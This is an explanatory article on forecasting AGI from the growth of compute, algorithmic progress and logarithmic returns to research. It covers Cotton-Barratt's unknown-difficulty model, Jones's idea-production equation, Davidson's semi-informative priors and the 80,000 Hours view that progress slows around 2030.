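# Forecasting AGI from growing inputs, diminishing returns and expected slowdowns

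## How inputs, returns and a threshold make a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. Nobody knows when or whether developers will build it. Forecasters have polled experts, consulted prediction markets and extrapolated the revenue of AI companies. Another method starts from the inputs to AI development. Developers have improved their systems largely by training them with more computation, better methods and more data. A forecaster who knows how fast these inputs grow, and how much a given increase improves the systems, can work out when the trend will reach whatever level they count as AGI.

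Forecasters have used this method for several decades, and their dates for AGI have ranged from 2010 to 2050. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, recounts the history. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the human brain's operations per second as his benchmark and predicted AGI for 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same benchmark around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, allowed for improving algorithms, and reached a median of 2050.

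The forecast date depends on four numbers: the growth rate of the inputs, the improvement they yield, the distance to the threshold, and the time at which growth slows. The slowdown matters because developers now multiply their inputs several times over every year, and chip factories, budgets and the supply of researchers cannot keep up with that indefinitely. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article updated in October 2026, the careers charity 80,000 Hours expects these bottlenecks to start around 2030.

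### The quantities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For frontier language models, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, for instance by training small models with a changed design. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total computing capacity over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and that serving users took the rest. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

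Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Researchers infer it by comparing models, since they can't count it directly as they can chips. 80,000 Hours uses a factor of three a year, while Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate about 3.5.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses four times as much training compute as a year ago, and its algorithms are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. 80,000 Hours uses these figures. Epoch AI's faster rate for training compute would make the growth fifteenfold.

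Data is the text, code, images and worked solutions from which models learn. Epoch AI estimates, according to Longterm Wiki, that the stock of high-quality text is about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Simple forecasts seldom include a separate term for data. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* assumes that data advances in proportion to algorithmic progress. It could advance faster, because developers can generate new training data by having a model solve problems with checkable answers, or more slowly, because much work has no such answers. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, guesses that treating data separately would lengthen his timelines a bit.

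Time horizon is a measure of output. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that an agent usually finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours. The tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs and are scored automatically, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. METR (2026) calculated in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023. The best models have since passed 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its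 measurements unreliable.

### Logarithmic returns

An input has logarithmic returns if every multiplication of it by a fixed factor adds the same amount of output. With one unit of output for each factor of ten:

| Input, as a multiple of the starting level | Output gained |
|---|---|
| 10x | 1 unit |
| 100x | 2 units |
| 1,000x | 3 units |

Each additional unit of output requires ten times as much added input as the one before. From a starting input of one unit, the first unit of output requires 9 more units of input, the second another 90 and the third another 900.

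Training language models brings diminishing returns. As compute rises exponentially, a model's error in predicting text falls about linearly, until it nears a floor. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law, and 80,000 Hours points to a similar one in benchmark scores. Research into better algorithms may also have diminishing returns if, as economists have argued, ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are gone.

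Growth that compounds every year cancels the diminishing returns. Suppose effective compute starts at 1 and grows by a factor G each year, so that after t years it stands at Gᵗ. If each factor of ten (an order of magnitude) adds k units of capability, the total gain is

k × log₁₀(Gᵗ) = k × t × log₁₀(G).

Capability therefore rises in a straight line, by k × log₁₀(G) a year. This gain depends on the growth factor of effective compute, G, and not on its level, so a forecast can be very sensitive to a slowdown in input growth even while inputs are still rising.

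Suppose an input grows tenfold a year for three years, from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000, and each tenfold increase adds one unit of output. In the fourth year growth falls to 1.5x, so the input rises by 500, to 1,500. That increase is more than five times the 90 added in the second year, but it yields only 0.18 units of output. An input slowdown here means a fall in the growth rate, so it can happen even while spending sets a record every year. The chip market has already slowed in this sense. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5x a year since.

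Measured progress only partly fits the straight line. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem step by step before answering. Among models without such training, the index rose by 6 points a year. Training compute did not start growing more than twice as fast in 2024, so the change in slope must have come mostly from other causes. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that three clearly sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward. A one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep fit best. Developers began making heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a reward for success) and letting models compute for longer when answering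 in the same few months, and the data do not separate the two effects. The yield per order of magnitude, k, can therefore change when developers find a new method, though a forecaster could equally count such a jump as a burst of algorithmic progress. Progress then follows a straight line again at a new slope, but the formula cannot predict whether another jump will come.

Time horizon, measured in hours, grows exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues model it as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. Gains in the horizon and the distance to a threshold are therefore counted in doublings instead of points on an index, but the arithmetic stays the same.

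### From a distance to a date

A forecaster can define the threshold by inputs or by outputs. Moravec and Cotra defined it as an amount of computation comparable to the brain's. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* starts with outputs. Its forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon, guess the horizon at which AI could replace a developer's whole coding staff, and convert that guess into the effective compute it would take. The later step from coding to almost all cognitive work relies on much rougher judgment.

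With a threshold in place and constant growth, the time remaining is distance divided by speed. Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, works through such a case. OpenAI's model o1 had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month of full-time work. At 218 days per doubling, the usual rate at the time, AI would cover the gap in 4.8 years. If o1's horizon had actually been twice as long, the forecast would be one doubling, or seven months, shorter. At METR's more recent rate of 131 days per doubling, the same eight doublings would take 2.9 years. Over long distances, errors in the speed change the forecast far more than errors in the starting point, as the paper also observes.

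A slowdown adds one more step. Let D be the distance to the threshold in orders of magnitude of effective compute, s the number of years until growth slows, and g₁ and g₂ the orders of magnitude gained per year before and after that moment. The time to arrival, T, is then:

T = D / g₁, if D ≤ g₁ × s

T = s + (D − g₁ × s) / g₂, if D > g₁ × s

The upper line applies if progress reaches the threshold before the slowdown. Otherwise the lower line applies, and progress continues at the old speed for s years, then covers the remaining distance at the new speed.

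This example illustrates the formula and is not a forecast. From January 2027, training compute grows by a factor of 4 a year and algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 12, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, a year. The threshold is a million times the starting level, or 6 orders of magnitude away. For comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates that effective compute increased about 300,000-fold, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023). If growth never slows, AI crosses the threshold after 6 / 1.08 = 5.6 years, in the summer of 2032.

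If the growth of training compute drops to 1.5x a year at the start of 2029 while algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute then grows by a factor of 4.5, or 0.65 orders of magnitude, a year. The 1.5x figure comes from 80,000 Hours, which considers it possible that from 2029 the makers of chip-factory equipment could support only about 20% more chips a year, with each chip improving by about 30%. The first two years cover 2.16 orders of magnitude, and the remaining 3.84 take another 5.9 years. The total of 7.9 years puts the crossing in late 2034.

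| Start of year | Orders of magnitude gained, no slowdown | Orders of magnitude gained, compute slows in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| 2031 | 4.32 | 3.46 |
| 2033 | 6.48 (past the threshold) | 4.77 |
| 2035 | 8.63 | 6.08 (past the threshold) |

The delay is only 2.3 years, despite the sharp drop in compute growth, because the example assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. In the slowdown case, training compute is about 170 times its January 2027 level when the threshold is crossed, which accounts for 2.2 of the six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms must supply the other 3.8, compared with 2.7 without the slowdown. The example therefore depends more on algorithms at a time when developers have less new compute for testing ideas. 80,000 Hours and Whitfill and colleagues both expect algorithmic progress to slow along with compute growth,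 and any such slowing would push the date beyond 2034.

The delay also grows with the distance to the threshold. In the example, each order of magnitude takes about eleven months before 2029 and about eighteen afterwards. A threshold reached before the slowdown is not delayed, and each order of magnitude still needed after the slowdown begins adds about seven months to the delay. Whitfill and colleagues find the same pattern in their projection, where a slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth delays AI's ability to complete month-long tasks by four years at 50% reliability and by seven years at 80%, the more distant goal.

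A forecaster who is unsure of the distance can turn the calculation into probabilities. Suppose that every distance from zero to 12 orders of magnitude seems equally likely. The chance of crossing the threshold in a given year is then the number of orders of magnitude covered that year divided by 12. With the example's growth rates, this is 9% a year up to 2029 and a little over 5% a year after it. Arguments that the next few years carry an unusual share of the probability of AGI rest on the fact that AI development covers the most orders of magnitude in those years. These arguments assume that the threshold may lie within the range that development is about to cross, but they don't require a belief that AGI is close. They would give a forecaster who is confident that 20 orders of magnitude remain no reason to expect AGI this decade.

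Real growth rates change gradually rather than in a single year, so the general rule is to add up the orders of magnitude gained each year until the sum reaches D. The two lines above are the simplest case. The formula also takes growth rates as given, but once AI systems do part of the research, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on how capable those systems already are, and the yearly gain can rise with the total gained so far. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* includes both slower input growth, which slows progress, and automated research, which speeds it up. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is over which effect is larger.

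### Four views and three questions

People who accept this arithmetic still reach very different conclusions. 80,000 Hours argues that either AI reaches AGI by around 2030 or progress then slows markedly. Whitfill and colleagues argue that progress slows in proportion to compute, because algorithmic progress depends on compute too. Others think that developers cannot repeat the gains of recent years, since some came from one-time shifts such as the expansion of reinforcement learning from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to more than half. Still others expect automated research to more than offset the slowdown. The newest evidence for this view is a METR study of November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 and attributed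 most of the acceleration to AI, although that attribution relies partly on METR's own judgment. These views differ on three questions of fact: how long compute, money and data can keep growing at close to the present rate; how fast algorithms improve, and whether researchers, human or artificial, can make up for scarce compute; and how far away AGI is on measurable scales.

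## Why returns to research may be logarithmic

The scaling laws of language models rest on direct measurements, but nobody has measured the returns to AI research nearly as well. Forecasters who expect these returns to be logarithmic therefore rely on more general arguments, some about problems of unknown difficulty and others from the economics of growth. Either kind of argument lets a forecaster convert the growth of inputs into a yearly chance of AGI.

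### Problems of unknown difficulty

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how much extra work improves the odds of solving a problem when nobody knows its difficulty even to within an order of magnitude. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling Goldbach's conjecture, and producing a machine superintelligence. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but planners could estimate the cost fairly well.

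He assumes that each problem has a difficulty D. People solve it completely once they have spent D resources, and not at all before then. A forecaster counts as ignorant of D if no range from X to 10X deserves more than about a 30% probability. On a logarithmic scale such a forecaster's beliefs form a broad hump, which Cotton-Barratt approximates with a flat box. The box runs from x, the least spending that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most that could plausibly be necessary. The chance of having solved the problem after spending z is the share of the box already covered:

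chance of success = log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Suppose success requires D units of research, where D is between 1 and 1,000,000 and each tenfold range is equally likely to contain it. Using 10 units then gives a one-in-six chance of success, 100 units a one-in-three chance, and 1,000 units an even chance. Each tenfold increase adds another sixth. If D lies between x and y, and z units have already been used, one more unit adds about 1/(z × ln(y/x)) to the chance of success. The value of another unit is therefore inversely proportional to the total already used.

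This curve describes a forecaster's expectations. The actual returns are zero until spending reaches D, when they all arrive at once. The expected curve should therefore change as the forecaster learns more about the problem. If a solution includes a routine part that takes 1,000 units, success is impossible below 1,000, and much of the probability may lie just above it. If people already know a slow method that takes 100,000 units, the chance of success rises logarithmically up to that point and then jumps.

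Cotton-Barratt also considers a forecaster who has no idea of the scale. This leads to a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds after z units have failed is α/z. The constant α sets how much probability lies at very high difficulties. Every doubling of effort again has the same chance of success, but there is no upper limit. He finds the box easier to use, because people can judge a plausible upper limit more easily than a value for α.

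### Fields with many problems

In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt argues that total progress in a research field, where many problems are solved one after another, also tends to grow with the logarithm of resources. The claim covers actual as well as expected progress. It requires that the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest.

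Suppose a field has ten problems that cost 1 unit each, ten that cost 10, ten that cost 100 and ten that cost 1,000. Researchers who start with the easiest solve ten problems for 10 units, twenty for 110, thirty for 1,110 and all forty for 11,110. If the problems are about equally valuable, each roughly tenfold increase in spending adds about the same benefit.

Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled the opposite extreme, in which they work on every problem at once with equal effort. He took 100 problems of equal value, each 5% harder than the last. As total spending rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the yield of one more unit fell by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. It fell more slowly because few problems remained by then, so each received more of the effort. With 200 problems, spread over more orders of magnitude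 of difficulty, the factor was 1.9. He doubts that real fields behave this way, because the number of questions under study usually grows as people do more work.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns in *Scientific Progress* (1978), which Cotton-Barratt discovered only after deriving his own. Rescher reasoned in the opposite direction. He observed that "first rate" discoveries came at a steady pace while the resources of science grew exponentially, and inferred that returns must be logarithmic. He suggested the limits of scientific instruments as a cause, which would apply only to some fields.

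Cotton-Barratt gives several more examples of logarithmic returns. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly with time, although spending on drug research has grown exponentially. Measures of people's quality of life rise roughly with the logarithm of what they consume, as they would if people bought the cheapest improvements first. In manufacturing, each doubling of output tends to cut unit costs by a fixed percentage. He explains this by assuming that manufacturers' discoveries grow with the logarithm of output and that each discovery cuts costs by a certain fraction. This would also explain Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips. Chip production has grown exponentially, so discoveries would have come at a steady rate, as they have in drugs, but each would have improved chips by a certain fraction.

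The cases support the law only loosely. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that drug approvals may have slowed for other reasons, and his account of manufacturing needs extra assumptions about how discoveries combine. He also expects the law to fail at the start of a field, when returns may be higher, and near its end, when they may be lower. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. In mature fields the first-rate group grew with the logarithm of the total, but in young fields it grew with the square root. Under square-root returns, a hundredfold increase in effort yields ten times the output. If AI research still behaves like a young field, assuming logarithmic returns would underestimate the progress from further growth in effort.

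Logarithmic returns are also a special case of a more general model. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* ranks opportunities by benefit per dollar and assumes that the number at each level follows a power law. If people take the best opportunities first, the benefit of the next dollar is proportional to spending to the power −η. Returns are exactly logarithmic when η = 1. The post cites a value of 0.375 that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used for the charity evaluator GiveWell. At that value, ten times the spending does about four times the good. Cotton-Barratt replied that a power law may suit cases with very many mediocre ways to spend money, but he still favoured assuming that the difficulty of important research breakthroughs is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

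### Ideas that get harder to find

Growth economists have a more explicit equation for research. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, wanted to repair earlier models in which a larger research effort permanently raised the growth rate, a prediction that the record of industrialized economies contradicted. In the notation that Whitfill and colleagues apply to AI, his equation is

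dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

- A is the level of technology, which in AI is the efficiency of algorithms. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is the research input. Economists often use the number of researchers or spending on research, while Whitfill and colleagues use experiment compute alone.
- λ is the return to adding research at one time. If λ = 1, twice the input produces twice the progress. If λ is below 1, it produces less than twice as much, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work.
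- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, the percentage growth of A depends only on the current research input. If β is positive, each doubling of A divides that percentage growth by 2^β unless the input rises.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, divide both sides by A to obtain the growth rate of technology:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ,

where θ is a constant. If A grows at a constant rate g_A, the right-hand side must be constant too. Its own growth rate, −β × g_A + λ × g_E, must therefore be zero, where g_E is the growth rate of the research input. It follows that

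g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.

In this steady state, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of research input. If they improve faster than that, progress slows because the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the extra input, and if they improve more slowly, progress speeds up because the extra input outweighs the growing difficulty. If research input stays constant, however large it is, the growth rate eventually falls close to zero.

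For example, suppose experiment compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year. If this is a steady state, these assumed rates imply that λ/β is log 3 / log 4, or about 0.79. If compute growth then fell to 1.5x a year, efficiency growth would eventually fall to 1.5^0.79, or about 1.38x a year.

Algorithmic progress takes time to adjust when the growth of compute changes. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this delay because they calculate that, at the recent growth rate of compute, algorithmic progress closes half the gap to its steady state within months. The equation implies that closing half the gap takes roughly ln 2 / (λ × g_E), where g_E is the input's continuous growth rate. For λ = 1, this is six months when the input grows fourfold a year, but about 20 months when it grows 1.5x a year. Algorithms would therefore keep improving faster than their new steady rate for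 some time after compute growth slowed.

In Jones's equation, technology is a power law of research. Erdil and colleagues solve the equation and find that A^β rises in proportion to the accumulated value of E^λ. When λ = 1, that accumulated value is simply all the research done so far, and once A is well above its starting level it grows roughly as total research to the power 1/β. If 1/β is 0.79, each tenfold increase in research multiplies efficiency by about six:

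| Total research | Efficiency of algorithms, A | log₁₀(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 38 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 234 | 2.37 |

Each tenfold increase in research multiplies algorithmic efficiency, A, by the same factor, so A follows a power law. Effective compute is A times training compute, and measured capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. Algorithmic research therefore has logarithmic returns in capability. Cotton-Barratt's account of manufacturing has the same structure, because the number of discoveries grows logarithmically and each discovery cuts costs by a certain fraction, which makes costs follow a power law.

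λ and β are difficult to estimate. Erdil and colleagues point out that software efficiency can't be measured directly, and that an innovation may save more compute in large systems than in small ones, or on one benchmark than on another. Research input is also hard to measure. When computer chess was new, the number of people working on leading chess programs grew much faster than the number of people programming games of any kind, so the two counts give different values for λ/β. Often no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming that research input has no effect (λ = 0). The equation describes how a slowdown in compute growth would slow algorithmic progress, but the data do not confirm it well enough to forecast the size of the effect.

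### From returns to a yearly chance

If probability is spread evenly over a range of the threshold's logarithm, a forecaster can convert growth in spending into a yearly chance of AGI. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, considers a problem whose funding grows by a fixed percentage each year. Total spending to date soon grows by the same percentage, so each year covers an equal width of the range on a log scale and has an equal chance of success. Suppose the total grows by a factor of G each year and the range ends at y/z times the present total. Covering the range then takes N = log(y/z) / log(G) years. If the solution lies in the range with probability p, the chance of success in each of those years is p/N.

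In the earlier example, with a threshold somewhere in the next 12 orders of magnitude and twelvefold growth a year, N is 11.1 years, which gives 9% a year if p = 1. If the forecaster is only 80% confident that the threshold is in that range, the figure is 7.2%.

If compute growth falls to 1.5x a year and algorithmic progress settles at 1.38x, effective compute grows 2.07x a year, or about 0.32 orders of magnitude, and each year's chance falls to 2.6%. This is about half what it would be if compute growth slowed but algorithms kept improving 3x a year.

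These percentages are the chances that a forecaster at the start assigns to each future year. The chance for the coming year, given that AGI has not yet arrived, is different because each year without AGI rules out the levels of effective compute already passed and shifts their probability to the remaining levels. If development has covered c orders of magnitude without AGI and will cover g more this year, the chance is g / (12 − c). The following table shows both figures for steady growth and for a slowdown at the start of year 3, assuming for simplicity that algorithmic progress slows immediately.

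| Year | Steady growth, seen from the start | Steady growth, if no AGI yet | Slowdown, seen from the start | Slowdown, if no AGI yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 9% | 11% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 6 | 9% | 16% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| 9 | 9% | 32% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| 11 | 9% | 89% | 2.6% | 4.3% |

The 89% depends entirely on the upper limit. Few forecasters would be that confident after ten years without AGI, because those years would be evidence that the limit was too low. A Pareto distribution has no such limit. If it gives a 9% chance of AGI in the first year, it gives the same chance in any later year of equal growth, provided AGI hasn't already arrived. After the same slowdown, it gives 2.7% each year.

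### Counting trials since 1956

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, starts from the history of failed attempts instead of a range of possible thresholds. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks how likely AGI should seem to someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and who has since learned only how many researchers and how much compute the field used each year, and that AGI had not arrived.

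The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). The 64 years of failure up to 2020 give a 1-in-66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But applied in 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes, 91% within ten years.

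Davidson replaces the initial 50% with a lower first-trial probability. He looked at how long other ambitious research goals, transformative technologies and famous mathematical conjectures took, and chose 1 in 300 per year, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. With his preferred setting for how fast failures should lower this estimate, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(300 + n). After 64 failures, that chance is 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%.

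A trial need not be a year. Davidson also counts each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years, or in the compute used for the largest AI system, as one trial. He thereby assumes that equal percentage increases have equal chances of success, as Cotton-Barratt does. Because these inputs grow fast, far more trials fit into the years before 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
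|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

If serious work towards AGI began only in 2000, the high estimates rise to 12%, 25% and 28%. Davidson combined the three definitions, gave 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The low and high versions of this combined estimate are 1% and 18% for 2036. He concludes that decades of failure are only weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. In his framework, someone can forecast less than about 5% for 2036 only if they expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

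In Davidson's model, each failure lowers the chance that the next trial will succeed, because the forecaster does not know how hard the problem is and takes each failure as a sign that it is harder. In the box model, each failure raises that chance, because the box has a known end and each failure brings it closer. This difference matters little over a few years but a great deal over several decades.

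The model doesn't use evidence of how capable current AI systems are. Epoch AI reports that Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the time fell far short of AGI. The same omission could now make them too low, because the model doesn't account for the capabilities AI has gained since. Davidson's 8% is best read as a starting point, to be revised using measurements of progress.

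### Units, range and the number of obstacles

A forecast that spreads probability evenly depends on the units used. Replacing a capability score with its logarithm doesn't change the forecast date by itself, because the threshold is converted too, but spreading probability evenly over the new scale does. If a forecaster gave equal probability to equal amounts of effective compute, up to a trillion times the present level, 90% of the probability would lie in the last of the 12 orders of magnitude, and the next few years would have almost none. Spreading probability evenly over calendar years would make input growth irrelevant. A logarithmic spread suits someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude of the effort required, but that person still has to choose whether to measure effort in compute, researchers or money. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is almost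 twice as high when he measures effort in compute as when he measures it in researcher-years.

What logarithmic returns would mean for the world also depends on the units. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes several positions on self-improving AI, including the view that performance on most interesting computing tasks rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. On this view, millions of artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. That conclusion follows if the logarithm applies to useful work, but not if it applies to an index on which each extra point corresponds to multiplying useful work. Logarithmic returns on a capability index are therefore not enough to determine how much AI will achieve.

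Each year's chance is inversely proportional to the width of the range. At twelvefold growth, a range of 6 orders of magnitude gives 18% a year, and a range of 24 gives 4.5%. Forecasters have some reason not to choose extremely wide ranges. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on comparing research priorities, takes a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources as its baseline and argues that most problems solvable in theory have at least a 1% chance. An even spread over 12 orders of magnitude implies 2.5% per doubling, and 1% would correspond to 30 orders. Whatever the width, a year of twelvefold growth has 3.4 times the chance of a year of 2.07-fold growth, provided that both fall inside the range and the spread there is even. Evidence that AGI is close or far off would make the spread uneven and change this ratio.

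It is also unclear whether AGI is one problem or many. Cotton-Barratt warns that a single sub-question may account for nearly all of a problem's difficulty, so solving the others may reveal little about how much work remains. His law for whole fields concerns the total value of many solutions, whereas AI that can do almost all cognitive work may need every one of several capabilities, and would then arrive only when the hardest is achieved. Suppose there are three independent capabilities, each with a threshold equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 12 orders of magnitude. The median distance to AGI rises from 6 orders of magnitude to 9.5, and the chance of reaching it in the first two years of twelvefold growth falls from 18% to 0.6%. Davidson found a similar effect when he required several goals instead of one, though in his models it mainly lowered the chances in the first decades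 after 1956. If one general method supplied all three capabilities, their thresholds would lie close together and the estimate would be closer to the one for a single problem. With separate obstacles, AGI is much more likely to fall beyond the years of fast growth, so a slowdown in inputs would delay it by more.

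## The view that progress reaches AGI by about 2030 or then slows

Benjamin Todd published the 80,000 Hours article in March 2025 and revised it in October 2026. He argues that AI progress will stay fast until at least 2028 and then slow around 2030, unless AI systems by then earn enough to pay for further growth or can do much of the research themselves. He thinks AGI could still arrive after 2030, and puts the chance of it arriving by 2035 above 50%, but he considers it more likely to arrive in the years to about 2030 than in equally long periods afterwards.

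### Four drivers until 2028

80,000 Hours attributes recent progress to four drivers. Developers train larger base models, use reinforcement learning to teach them to reason, and let them compute for longer on each question. They also give models memory, tools and a planning loop, together called scaffolding, so they can work as agents on multi-step tasks. All four depend on growing compute and a growing research workforce.

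Todd expects the drivers to last until at least 2028 because companies are already building data centres that could train a model with 100 times the compute of GPT-4 that year. A training run on the scale he projects would cost about $10 billion, and frontier models already bring in about $100 billion a year. A shortage of text matters less than it did, because developers can also train models on machine-generated solutions that a program has checked.

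He also expects at least one new driver of progress by 2030. When the gains from larger base models seemed to fade in 2024, training models to reason took over. By his count, a new driver has appeared every one or two years, and a deeper advance, such as the neural network design behind today's language models, has appeared about every ten years.

### Where the trends lead

Todd first extrapolates frontier AI revenue, which has more than tripled every year for over four years. He guesses that systems earning $10 trillion a year would be close to AGI, meaning AI that can do most remote work. Revenue would have to grow a hundredfold from today's level to reach that figure, which would take 4.2 years if it tripled annually, until the end of 2030. 80,000 Hours also reports that growth has sped up, from 3x in 2024 to 4.7x in 2025 and 5.5x so far in 2026. At 5.5x a year, the same increase would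 take 2.7 years.

The $10 trillion is an order-of-magnitude guess. Todd considers $100 trillion too high because it is close to the world's total output, and $1 trillion too low. At threefold annual growth, a tenfold error in either direction moves the date by about two years.

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that extrapolating from the best years of Tesla or the software industry would have shown them taking over the world economy. Revenue will keep growing only if the technology keeps improving, which is the point in dispute. Todd accepts that growth would slow if capabilities stopped advancing, but he gives a reason for it to continue. As Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains, a developer with twice the compute can run twice as many copies of a model. If the developer also trains a better model, output more than doubles.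 But prices would probably fall as supply grew, so this is a better reason to expect growth in useful output than in revenue.

Todd's second extrapolation uses the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In September 2026, models could complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. If this length keeps doubling every four months, it would reach a month in 2028 and several years in 2029 or 2030. If it doubles every seven months, as it did before 2024, it would reach a month in early 2030. Todd thinks AI that could do year-long coding tasks would still fall a little short of AGI, because it might manage only days or weeks of less structured work.

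### Why growth should slow around 2030

Compute for AI has grown faster than the chip industry because AI has taken a rising share of the industry's output. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips now take up around half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. After one more doubling, AI would be using all of that capacity, and growth would depend on new factories and their lithography machines, which come from a single company, ASML. Training compute has also grown faster than total AI compute, at about 4x a year versus 3x, because developers have devoted a larger share to training, and that share cannot rise above 100% either.

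Another hundredfold increase after 2028 would cost trillions of dollars, which companies could afford only if AI revenue also reached trillions. Electricity is also a constraint. AI chips may use 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would need 40%.

The research workforce can't keep multiplying either. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 in March 2025. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* has since put the number at 7,400, with growth of 2x a year. Four more years at that rate would take it to about 118,000. Google DeepMind has 6,700 employees and is growing more slowly, at 1.4x a year. Todd expects growth in the research workforce to slow in the early 2030s.

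He estimates that progress that takes two years at the current pace would take three to five years if compute growth fell to 1.5x a year, and five to seven if workforce growth also slowed dramatically. The growth rates used in the previous section give similar results of 3.3 years if only compute slows, and 6.8 years if algorithmic progress also falls to 1.38x a year.

### The probability before and after 2030

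If multiplying the inputs by a given factor always has about the same chance of producing AGI, AGI is more likely to arrive in a year of fast growth than in a year of slow growth. 80,000 Hours gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, and 30% to a medium scenario, in which progress slows from about 2029 but such AI still arrives before 2036. The remaining 30% covers everything else, including a wait of decades. Todd assumes no major pause in AI development and says the numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day.

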